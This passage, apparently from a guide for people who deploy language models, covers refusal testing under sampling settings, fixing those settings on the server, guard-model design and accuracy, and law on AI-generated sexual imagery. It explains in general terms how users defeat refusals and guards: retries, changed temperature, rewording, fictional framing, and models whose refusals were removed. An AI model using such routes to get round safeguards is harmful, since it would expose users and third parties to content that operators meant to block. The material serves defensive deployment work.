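Operators should test the whole system through the same route as a user, with the exact model file, system prompt, chat template, sampling settings, reasoning mode and tools. Default settings are easy to overlook. Ollama's default temperature is 0.8, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), while Broadwater notes that safety benchmarks often use a temperature of zero. A published refusal rate may therefore come from settings that the operator never uses.

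The operator also needs several replies to each request. For the Llama model in Larsen's study, a single reply matched the majority decision 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Three replies raised the latter figure to 94.8%. But a majority decision can hide rare failures. If a model complies once in 20 attempts, most small samples will contain only refusals.

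Broadwater estimated how often each model fails and found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt. Fifty refusals in a row don't prove that a model will always refuse a request. At 95% confidence, its failure rate for that request could still be as high as about 6%. Testing many requests gives a better estimate of the average failure rate, but may still miss a request that fails often.

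In 9,000 replies at temperature 0, Broadwater found harmful text in about 1.3% of those from the smaller gpt-oss model and 5.4% of those from a small Gemma model. All the test prompts concerned safety or security risks, so to estimate the number of harmful replies, an operator should multiply these rates only by the number of similar requests, which may be a small part of the total. If the shopkeepers' website gets 10,000 questions a month and 1% are like the ones in the test, the gpt-oss model would produce about one harmful reply a month.

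This calculation assumes that people don't keep trying after a refusal. If a model refused with probability 0.99 every time, independently of its earlier replies, ten attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing an answer. At 0.91, the chance would be about 60%. In practice, failures to refuse are concentrated in borderline requests, so repeating a request helps a lot with those and hardly at all with others.

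Larsen calculated how many attempts a user would need to get a full answer, counting only requests that a model had fully answered at least once in testing. The median was two, which means the model answered a typical request in this group about half the time. The figure doesn't apply to requests that the model almost always refuses. An operator can watch for accounts that keep resending a refused request and limit how often they can retry.

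How an operator scores the replies can completely change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test with 100 replies to each of 50 requests at Ollama's default temperature. The success rate was 100% if a request counted as successful when at least one reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a standard list. Other scoring methods gave sharply different results, since a reply can avoid every listed phrase and still be incoherent or useless. Reading some of the replies is a useful check before trusting an automatic score.

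Missing answers should be counted separately from safe and unsafe ones. In one set of requests, Latif and colleagues got a final answer from a small reasoning model only 63.8% of the time, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7% with no change in the model's behavior.

Operators should also be wary of small differences between models. When Latif and colleagues ran a greedy test twice with the same recorded settings, one retrained model looked 3.0 percentage points worse than the original in one run and 5.5 points better in the other. They based their main comparison on eight replies to each request instead.

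### Fixing the settings on the server

These tests are useful only if the settings stay the same afterwards. In the OpenAI format, which many serving programs accept, each request can set its own temperature and cut-off. A user who can send requests directly to the serving software may therefore be able to choose settings the operator never tested.

The website or reverse proxy can prevent users from changing the sampling settings by replacing any they send with the operator's own. It should do the same with the reasoning mode and the system prompt, and limit how many replies a user can request at once. A fiction-writing service could still let people choose between more predictable and more varied text if the operator has tested each option. The operator should record the settings alongside the model version and repeat the tests after changing the model file or upgrading the serving software.

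Some hosted models don't offer a temperature control. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or cut-off in a request. Removing the control doesn't make a model's replies identical. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) repeatedly tested how far nine models without a temperature control could count, and the results varied slightly between runs. A developer who moves from one of these models to a self-hosted one may not realise that users can now change the temperature.

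### When the refusals have been removed

None of these measures can protect a model once someone has changed its weights to remove refusals, because they only preserve or detect refusals the model already tends to give. If an uncensored model refuses a request with probability 0.01 at T=1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this to about one in 10,000, and with greedy decoding it never refuses. In the two-outcome example, raising the temperature to 2 would increase the probability to 0.09, but the model would still comply 91% of the time.

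Refusal-gated decoding can't help either. The model would comply in its trial reply, so the software would discard that reply and generate another with the same altered weights. Howard and colleagues state that their method adds no protection when a model's greedy reply answers a harmful prompt. Repeated testing can show which requests an uncensored model still refuses, but the deployer needs a check outside the model to block the rest.

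## How a guard model checks requests and responses

A guard model can provide this outside check even when the main model refuses nothing, because it is trained separately, with its own definition of unsafe content. It reads a request, a response or both, and estimates whether the text breaks a set of rules. Developers usually make one by further training a small language model on text that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe.

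### From text to decision

Suppose the relative who runs the shopkeepers' website installs a guard. A visitor asks how thieves defeat security tags, and the main model writes an answer. The website sends the guard both the question and the answer, because an answer can be hard to judge alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) points out that whether an offer to share a recipe is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for.

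The guard compares the text with a set of categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a guard from Alibaba, lists 28 categories, from drug crimes to unqualified legal advice. The first token this guard generates gives its decision, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The guard can then write an explanation, but the website doesn't have to wait for it.

Google's ShieldGemma gets its score in a similar way. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the operator gives it a text and a policy, and it compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if the text breaks the policy. If the scores for the two tokens are z_yes and z_no, the probability of a violation is

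p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This is the temperature formula again, with T=1 and only two possible tokens.

The operator then needs to set a threshold, the score at which the guard flags a text. A threshold of 0.5 is common but arbitrary. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also wrongly flags more harmless text. An operator may accept many false alarms to catch sexual content involving children but very few to catch swearing, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category. Alibaba's researchers did this for PGuard, a guard described below, with thresholds from 10% to 99%.

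A flag has no effect until the operator's software acts on it. The website could stop the reply, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it finish and send it to a person for review. The best choice depends on the subject. Cutting off a conversation about suicide without explanation could make things worse, so a message with a helpline number is probably better. For the question about security tags, the relative might just keep a record.

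### Fixed categories and written policies

Many guards come with fixed categories, so whoever installs one also gets its developer's view of what is unsafe. HaloGuard treats a rude answer as safe if it gives no practical help with causing harm, which makes it a poor choice for an operator who mainly wants to stop insults. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that four training-data filters had let through. Of the sentences that Qwen3Guard, another Alibaba guard, called unsafe, 22.8% were flagged for a politically sensitive topic. A site for political debate would probably want to ignore that category.

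Categories can also mix lawful and unlawful material. PGuard puts pornography in the same category as non-consensual sexual conduct and date-rape drugs, so an adult fiction service that switched this category off would lose the check on all three. The abuse of children has a separate category.

Other guards apply a policy that the operator writes. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three billion weights from the French company Mistral. It treats moderation as a yes-or-no question about a text and a policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers used it to apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. They gave it the full policy and had it score every post on ten questions, one for each kind of harm. They treated a post as safe if no score reached 0.5, and otherwise gave it the label with the highest score. Meta's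 Llama Guard 4 checks text against Meta's own categories by default, so the researchers had to override its instructions to make it use Bluesky's.

A model that can read a policy may still apply it incorrectly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. The models had to name every rule that a conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models and guards tested, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model couldn't have seen in training.

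Naming the exact set of broken rules is harder than deciding whether to block a reply, so these percentages understate how useful such a guard might be. Still, the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is a good reason to write short rules that don't depend on one another. A small operator may do best with something in between, such as the larger version of YuFeng-XGuard, which has built-in categories that operators can widen, narrow or add to without retraining it.

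### Checking a reply while the model writes it

A request is complete when the guard reads it, but the model generates a response token by token, and users expect to see the text as it is generated. The operator has to choose how much of the response the guard should read before judging it.

| Unit the guard checks | What the user can see before a block | Context available | Work for the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
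| Full response | Nothing if the server holds the reply back, otherwise all of it | Complete | One check per reply |
| Sentence | Earlier sentences, if the server holds back each new one until it passes | Everything up to the end of that sentence | One check per sentence |
| Token | Often part of the harmful passage | May end in the middle of a phrase | A score for every token, or every few tokens |

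Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* for checking replies one sentence at a time. Their system holds back each new sentence while the guard reads the user's question and the whole reply so far, and releases it only if the guard finds nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the main model writes the next sentence. In a simulation with replies of about 160 tokens in 16 pieces, each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the main model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds per reply. Running the checks while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, and about 100 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second.

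Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences. It wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses at some point, though the rate was 15.2% on one set. Repeated checking makes false alarms hard to avoid. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a safe response would have about an 8% chance of being stopped. Guards trained on full responses can do much worse when they check sentence by sentence. On SentGuard's own test set, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59.4% of safe responses this way.

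StreamGuard tries to predict harm before it appears. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) had four language models each continue partial responses four times. Another guard scored the 16 completed texts for each partial response from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict their average score from the partial response. If 12 completed texts scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even if the partial response contained nothing dangerous.

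In a test on 813 unsafe responses, the largest version of StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. A comparable version of Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions. Even when a guard stopped a response by the end of the first harmful sentence, a user could already have read nearly all of that sentence.

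In the same experiment, earlier intervention led to more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the guard on the worst of the 16 scores instead of their average, it stopped 95.1% of unsafe responses in time, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the lowest score cut false alarms to 4.1%, but the guard stopped only 82.5% of unsafe responses in time.

All these results may make early detection look easier than it is. In 91% of StreamGuard's timing tests, the harm was already in the first sentence. Lenin and colleagues found the same pattern in their training data, where 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. A guard trained on those data mostly learned to judge the question and ignore the answer. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair replied to the same question, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed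 safe. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs and flagged both in 45.8%.

Training on matched pairs of answers helped, but it made the guard worse on standard tests. Lenin and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the original and retrained guards. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged guard detected the turn to harm 47.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the retrained guard. Detecting that turn is very important for role-play services, where a conversation can drift for a long time before it becomes harmful.

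### Building the guard into the main model

A separate guard needs its own memory and computing time. PGuard instead reuses calculations that the main model is already making. As Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, explain, it works in five steps:

1. As the main model processes each token, PGuard copies the activations from three of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.
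2. It combines them into a weighted average, x_t = g_1 h_1 + g_2 h_2 + g_3 h_3. Here the h's are the activations from the three layers at token t, and the g's are weights that add up to 1. PGuard recalculates the weights for every token, because the useful signal can appear in different layers.
3. The simplest version judges each token from this average alone. Two other versions also keep a running summary of earlier tokens, so they can notice harm that builds up over a passage.
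4. Small classifiers turn the result into probabilities for 29 categories of risk.
5. The serving software sends these scores along with the reply, and the operator's application compares them with its thresholds and decides what to do.

The researchers trained only the added parts, not the main model's weights, so PGuard doesn't change what the model writes unless the application acts on a score. PGuard can also check the user's request before the model starts to answer.

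On a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, PGuard reduced tokens generated per second by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the version of PGuard and the length of the prompt. Running a second large model as a guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times the original. The PGuard version with the highest overhead originally slowed the Qwen model by 4.55%. The researchers cut this to 1.53% in the same test, partly by calculating scores only at intervals while still updating the running summary at every token.

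However, PGuard depends heavily on the main model, so developers have to retrain it for every new model, even one from the same family. It runs on the serving software SGLang, and a version for vLLM is still in development, so people running a model at home with Ollama can't use it yet. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the thresholds of a guard like this stop working properly after someone updates the underlying model.

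This dependence is a particular concern with uncensored models. Alibaba tested PGuard with its ordinary Qwen models. Editing out a model's refusals changes the activations that PGuard reads and may weaken the signals it relies on, so an operator would have to retrain and retest PGuard for such a model. A separate guard reads only the text, so changes to the main model's weights can't affect how it works, although they may give it more harmful text to catch.

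### How accurate open guard models are

Most comparisons of guards report a single number called F1. It combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Operators usually care more about the miss rate, which is the share of harmful texts the guard fails to flag, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags. Guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely on both rates.

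The table uses results from *PGuard*. The F1 scores are averages over eight sets of responses. The last two columns use examples that the researchers treated as harmless, taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Guard | F1 on responses | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 0.881 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, full response, 8B | 0.866 | 13.0% | 3.9% |
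| PGuard, on a 9B model | 0.860 | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, token by token, 8B | 0.830 | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.816 | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 0.769 | 15.0% | 10.4% |

WildGuard has the second-lowest F1 score but the fewest false alarms, so an operator who chose by F1 alone would probably overlook it. Every guard flagged more harmless requests than harmless responses. An alarming question often gets a harmless answer, so an operator who wants few false alarms should consider relying mainly on the response check. Alibaba ran the comparison and developed four of the six guards. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, since real conversations are never entirely harmless.

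Guard models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many harmful requests they miss and how many harmless texts they flag. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores on requests of 88.8% for its own guard and 88.5% for a DeepSeek model. With thresholds set so that each guard flagged at most 5% of safe texts, the Iris guard missed 21.4% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model missed 53.4%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from another vendor, reports that its guard flagged 9.8% of harmless texts, while a Qwen3Guard model with nearly the same F1 score flagged more than twice as many. Vendors tend to publish comparisons that favor their own products, but both results show why an operator should ask for more than F1 scores.

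Some guards reason in writing before they decide, which takes time and doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one such guard with 8 billion weights took 792 milliseconds per decision. The paper's own guard, which reasons in its activations and writes an explanation only on request, took 57 milliseconds and scored about one point higher on average. The paper also found that a single setting could change the ranking. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Treating controversial requests as safe raised the 8-billion-weight model's F1 score on requests from 76.5% to 83.7%, but treating controversial responses as safe lowered its score on responses from 81.3% to 79.1%.

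### Why scores differ between test sets

The same guard model can score much higher on one test than on another. Llama Guard 3 averaged 81.9% F1 on responses in Yu and colleagues' tests, 70.5% in Lenin and colleagues' comparison, and 65.1% in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The three groups used different sets of responses and averaged the scores differently.

HaloGuard's results show how much a guard's errors can vary even when the decision rule stays the same:

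| Test set | Unsafe responses in the set | False positives | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| XSTest | 17.5% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 85.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 27.0% | 7.9% | 83.5% |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 83.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 81.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 4.9% | 30.1% | 71.9% |

Part of the difference in F1 comes from the mix of safe and unsafe responses. HaloGuard's error rates on SafeRLHF were more than three times those on XSTest, yet its F1 scores were less than four points apart. XSTest contains mostly safe responses, so even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags relative to correct ones. With the same error rates and SafeRLHF's mix, the XSTest F1 score would be about 95%.

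A guard model's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. It caught only 54% of attempts to hijack a model that uses tools, at a similar false-positive rate. Meta had trained it for a different task, recognising harmful content.

People also disagree about the right answers. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an earlier version of HaloGuard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to differences in policy. They were judging their own guard by their own rules, so another team might have attributed fewer errors to these causes. They also used mistakes on these six test sets to decide what new training examples to write. They kept the test responses out of the training data, but the scores in the table are probably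 better than HaloGuard would get on unfamiliar text.

### Why most flags can be wrong

On a real service, harmful text is usually much rarer than in a test set. If a server produces 100,000 responses and 1% of them break the operator's policy, a guard that catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag 850 responses correctly and 2,970 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
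|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Follows the policy | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,820 | 96,180 | 100,000 |

Of the 3,820 flags, 850 are correct, or about 22%. The guard wrongly flags only a small percentage of harmless responses, but there are 99 times as many of these as harmful ones, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the same guard would have a precision of about 97% and an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.35 on this server.

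*Baszta* (2026) cites a comparison on real Polish user traffic, where probably only a few percent of messages were harmful. The precision of three guards was 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7%. The lowest figure belonged to a small Qwen3Guard model, which has categories that the comparison didn't cover, so some of its flags counted as wrong may have been right under its own rules.

Whether a precision of 22% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the server blocks every flagged response, users lose 2,970 harmless replies and may look for a service with fewer restrictions. If a person spends a minute reviewing each flag, the work takes about 64 hours and still doesn't catch the 150 harmful responses the guard model missed. Cutting the false positive rate from 3% to 0.5% would raise precision to about 63%, but the model wouldn't catch any more harmful responses.

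Operators can reduce false alarms by having a second guard check only what the first one flags. In Alibaba's test on ordinary responses, PGuard alone blocked 0.215%. Adding the slower YuFeng-XGuard cut this to 0.056%, and the second guard had to process only about one response in 500. It can't catch anything the first guard misses, so the first needs a fairly low threshold for flagging.

A guard can also make fewer errors by leaving the cases it is least confident about to a person or a larger model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard for text and images that deferred the least confident half of its cases. Its error rate on the cases it kept fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. If a larger model can't decide the deferred half, reviewing it by hand is a lot of work for a small operator.

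### Testing the guard apart from the model

When an operator sends harmful requests to a server, refusals may come from either the guard or the main model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their guard replaced each blocked answer with a fixed sentence, so they could count its blocks exactly.

One test paired WildGuard with two open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise. When the requests were disguised, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful request arrived as an image, all the refusals came from the model, because WildGuard reads only text.

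In another version of the test, the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind each disguise. It blocked 98 out of 100 and was credited with 99% of the refusals. No real server could give a guard this information, but Zhang and colleagues found that published test software makes it easy to supply it by accident during testing. An operator reading such results could badly overestimate the guard's effectiveness.

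This mistake matters most for the operator of an uncensored model. In one of the tests, the guard blocked 28 out of 100 disguised requests and the model refused another 34, so together they stopped 62. If the model never refused, the guard would still block 28, but the model would answer the other 72.

One model usually answered harmful requests contained in images, and without a guard, 60% of its responses were harmful. Two guards that read only text left the rate at 59% and 61%, while a guard that could read images cut it to 2%. If the model had refused most of these requests by itself, the text-only guards would have appeared to work.

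An operator should record the guard's decisions separately from the main model's, and test the guard on a fixed set of harmful and harmless texts without running the main model. If the server will run an uncensored model, the set should include answers from that model, because a guard trained on milder text may not recognise them. The share of refusals that come from the guard does not measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself.

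### Where guards fail

Guards tend to be weaker in languages that are scarce in their training data. The multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. It also wrongly flagged 12.8% of safe Hindi responses, compared with 4.7% in English. The guard was meant to cover these languages, so an operator whose users write in other languages, or mix several in one message, should expect higher error rates until a test shows otherwise.

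Even in a familiar language, a guard can misjudge what a text means because of the words it uses. For example, members of a group may use a slur about themselves with affection. ShieldGemma's hate policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed slur could fall under both rules. Word lists are even cruder, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites 2021 research showing that such lists suppressed harmless writing by sex educators and gay and transgender people.

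Fiction is especially hard to moderate, and it is a common reason to choose an uncensored model. A murderer's threats in a novel can look the same as real ones, and a story can also disguise a request for working instructions to cause harm. PGuard's developers say that deep role-play and fictional framing may let harmful text escape detection. A strict guard would block legitimate horror writing, while a lenient one may let through almost anything a character says. Separate rules for each part of the service may work better than a single threshold. The operator could allow violence in the fiction section but strictly limit sexual content involving children and usable technical instructions for causing harm everywhere.

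People who try to get around a guard are harder to stop than people who trigger it by accident. The rewordings and long conversations that get past a model's refusals can also get past a guard. Good results on a fixed list of known tricks don't show how well a guard will work against a person who learns from each failure, and PGuard's developers acknowledge that they tested only fixed lists. Limiting how often each account can send requests also helps against deliberate attempts.

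A guard can also miss text that the operator forgot to send it. HaloGuard's training data covers only final answers, not the reasoning that some models write beforehand. An application that shows users this reasoning needs a guard that can check it.

Finally, the operator can turn the guard off. No guard discussed here can prevent the main model from running without it. The operator can also raise the thresholds until the guard flags almost nothing, or ignore its flags, and users could not tell from the website.

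### Whom a guard protects

A guard is most useful when the operator and the users are different people and the operator wants it to work. If the server is set up properly, users can't change the thresholds or bypass the guard to reach the model directly. The guard can then protect a teenager from a sexual conversation, or a visitor in distress from a reply that encourages self-harm. It can also protect people who never use the service, such as an ex-partner whom a user wants to threaten. The operator benefits too, because a stranger is less likely to use the server for something the operator would have to explain.

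These interests can conflict. A company that sells uncensored role-play loses customers when the guard wrongly interrupts a story, but it may never hear about the people harmed by what the guard misses, so it has a reason to set the thresholds too high. Publishing the policy, the false-positive rate and the miss rate would at least let outsiders see how the company balanced the two kinds of error, although they would have to trust it to run the guard it had tested.

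When the operator and user are the same person, a guard model does little against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to generate threats on their own computer can leave the guard out. It can still prevent accidents. For example, a person who drafts customer replies with an uncensored model may want a warning before sending an abusive sentence. A guard is more effective against deliberate misuse when a parent runs the model for a family, as long as the child doesn't have the administrator's password.

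## Criminal and regulatory law on generated content and the tools that make it

The law applies to what a model produces even if the deployer runs it without a guard, and it increasingly applies to the tools people build with the model. No EU, UK or US federal law bans uncensored text models as such. The legal risk depends on whether a person possesses a model, alters it, generates content with it or offers it to others, since one of these acts can be lawful when another is a crime.

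Most of the newest offences concern images, video and sound. They affect a text model mainly when someone connects it to an image or voice generator, as a role-play service might do to give its characters faces. Older laws on obscenity, terrorism, threats and fraud also cover text.

### Possessing a model

Keeping a general-purpose text model on a computer is generally legal in all three places, even if someone has removed its refusals. The EU's AI Act regulates putting AI on the market and using it, not possessing it. US federal law doesn't make it an offence to possess a model either, although Tennessee made it a felony in 2025 to possess software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

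The UK has gone further with section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to possess a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create sexual images of children or to make creating them easier. This can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights could count. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they possessed, or that they received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover criminal investigations and the work of the intelligence services and Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

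This offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Most of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the offence will apply throughout the UK.

An ordinary uncensored text model doesn't seem to fit the definition, because nobody made or adapted it to produce abuse images of children. An image model that somebody retrained on such images clearly does. Courts will have to decide whether the definition also covers image models whose makers removed every restriction for general use, knowing that some people would use them to produce abuse images.

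### Altering a model

Under the AI Act, someone who retrains an open-weight model rarely becomes legally responsible for it in the way its original developer is. Providers of general-purpose models have to adopt a copyright policy, summarise their training data and, unless an open-source exemption applies, write technical documentation. A person who modifies such a model takes on these duties only if the change is significant, and then only for the modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

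Removing refusals comes nowhere near that. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 calculations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10^24. Retraining the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18, or one 500,000th of the threshold. Editing the weights directly usually takes even less.

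The Commission's threshold measures how much compute went into a change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. But the Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model changes the risks enough to make the modifier a provider, regardless of how much compute the removal used. It is unsettled whether that argument would succeed.

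Someone can also become the provider of an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other components, such as a user interface. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model and offers it under its own name is the provider of the chatbot, even if it never changed the model's weights.

UK law deals with alteration more directly, through two offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that cover people who make or adapt tools for certain kinds of image. Section 99 concerns fake intimate images, such as those produced by apps that undress people in photographs.

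| | Child sexual abuse image-generators (section 72) | Intimate-image generators (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting one | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing one | Offence | No offence |
| Supplying or offering one | Offence | Offence |
| How to judge its purpose | The Act sets no separate test | What a reasonable person would think in the circumstances |
| Main defence | No knowledge or cause for suspicion (possession and supply only) | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
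| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by July 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

The "reasonable steps" defence in section 99 suits a company that runs an image generator on its own servers, because the company can check requests, block real people's photographs and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights can do much less. They could add a filter, but any user could delete it. It is unclear whether publishing the weights with a removable filter would count as taking all reasonable steps, or whether the only reasonable step would be not to publish them.

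Under both offences, a director or manager who consents to or connives in the company's conduct is personally guilty. A hosting site such as Hugging Face isn't guilty merely because a user uploads such a tool, provided the site didn't know what the file was and removes the file promptly after finding out.

US federal law has no comparable offence of altering a model. Prosecutors can use the alteration as evidence in a case about the resulting images, as they did against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin.

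### Generating sexual images of children

According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg. Prosecutors allege that he installed the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and created hundreds of images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16.

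The government concedes that the images don't show a real child and that nobody can link them to one. This matters because American courts have treated real and imaginary children differently for decades:

1. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that people have a right to possess obscene material in their own homes.
2. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish private possession of sexual images of real children, whom the material harms.
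3. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a broad federal ban on virtual child pornography. The government had argued that such images could encourage offenders, help them groom children and make images of real abuse harder to prosecute. The court rejected these arguments.

Congress then passed a narrower law against obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, whether or not the child exists. Prosecutors used this law against Anderegg. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, would have to find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient (roughly, unhealthy sexual) interest. It must show or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. And it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

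A district judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that *Stanley* protected the private possession of obscene images that involve no real child, and that the government's reasons for an exception were too close to those the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. The judges were uneasy about this because nobody in 2002 could have imagined today's image generators, but they said that only the Supreme Court could change its precedents.

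The decision doesn't establish a right to make such images. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain, and production alone carries five to 20 years in prison. Someone in Anderegg's position might therefore be free to keep an image at home but still face prosecution for generating it there. The appeal left open whether *Stanley* also protects private production. The ruling doesn't protect images of real children, including those that put an identifiable child's face on another body.

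The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and courts elsewhere could disagree. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI. The case for clarifying the law is fairly strong, since realistic fakes make it harder for investigators to tell which images show a child who needs help. Many states have extended their laws to AI-generated images of children, and their bans on private possession raise the same constitutional question.

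UK law treats a realistic generated indecent image of a child as a "pseudo-photograph". Making one carries up to 10 years in prison, even if the maker keeps it at home. A separate offence covers possession of certain obscene drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images of children.

EU countries must criminalise producing and possessing child sexual abuse images, including realistic images of children who don't exist. But a 2011 directive lets each country exempt a person who makes such realistic images and keeps them for private use, as long as the person used no pornography involving real people who are or look like children and there is no risk of the images spreading. A case like Anderegg's may therefore be decided differently in different member states. MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes* reports a provisional deal on a new directive that expands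 the offences to cover AI-generated material. The new directive still needed formal adoption when EUbusiness described it, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

### Generating intimate images of adults

For sexual images of adults, the law depends on consent. In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake without the depicted person's consent. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to intentionally create such an image or ask someone else to create one. A person can therefore commit a crime by generating such an image on a private computer, even if they never show it to anyone.

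The Take It Down Act, a US federal law since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. The Act does not criminalise generating a fake of an adult without publishing it or threatening to.

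Most states also have laws on intimate deepfakes, and some apply even before anything is distributed. Texas, for example, punishes people who produce sexually explicit deepfakes without consent as well as people who distribute them. An American who generates such an image at home may therefore break state law but not federal law.

A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise creating sexual deepfakes and then making them accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The AI Act also bans using AI to make these images, but the ban applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. It therefore probably doesn't cover someone who generates an image at home for private use. Whether that is a crime depends on national law.

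### Generating criminal text

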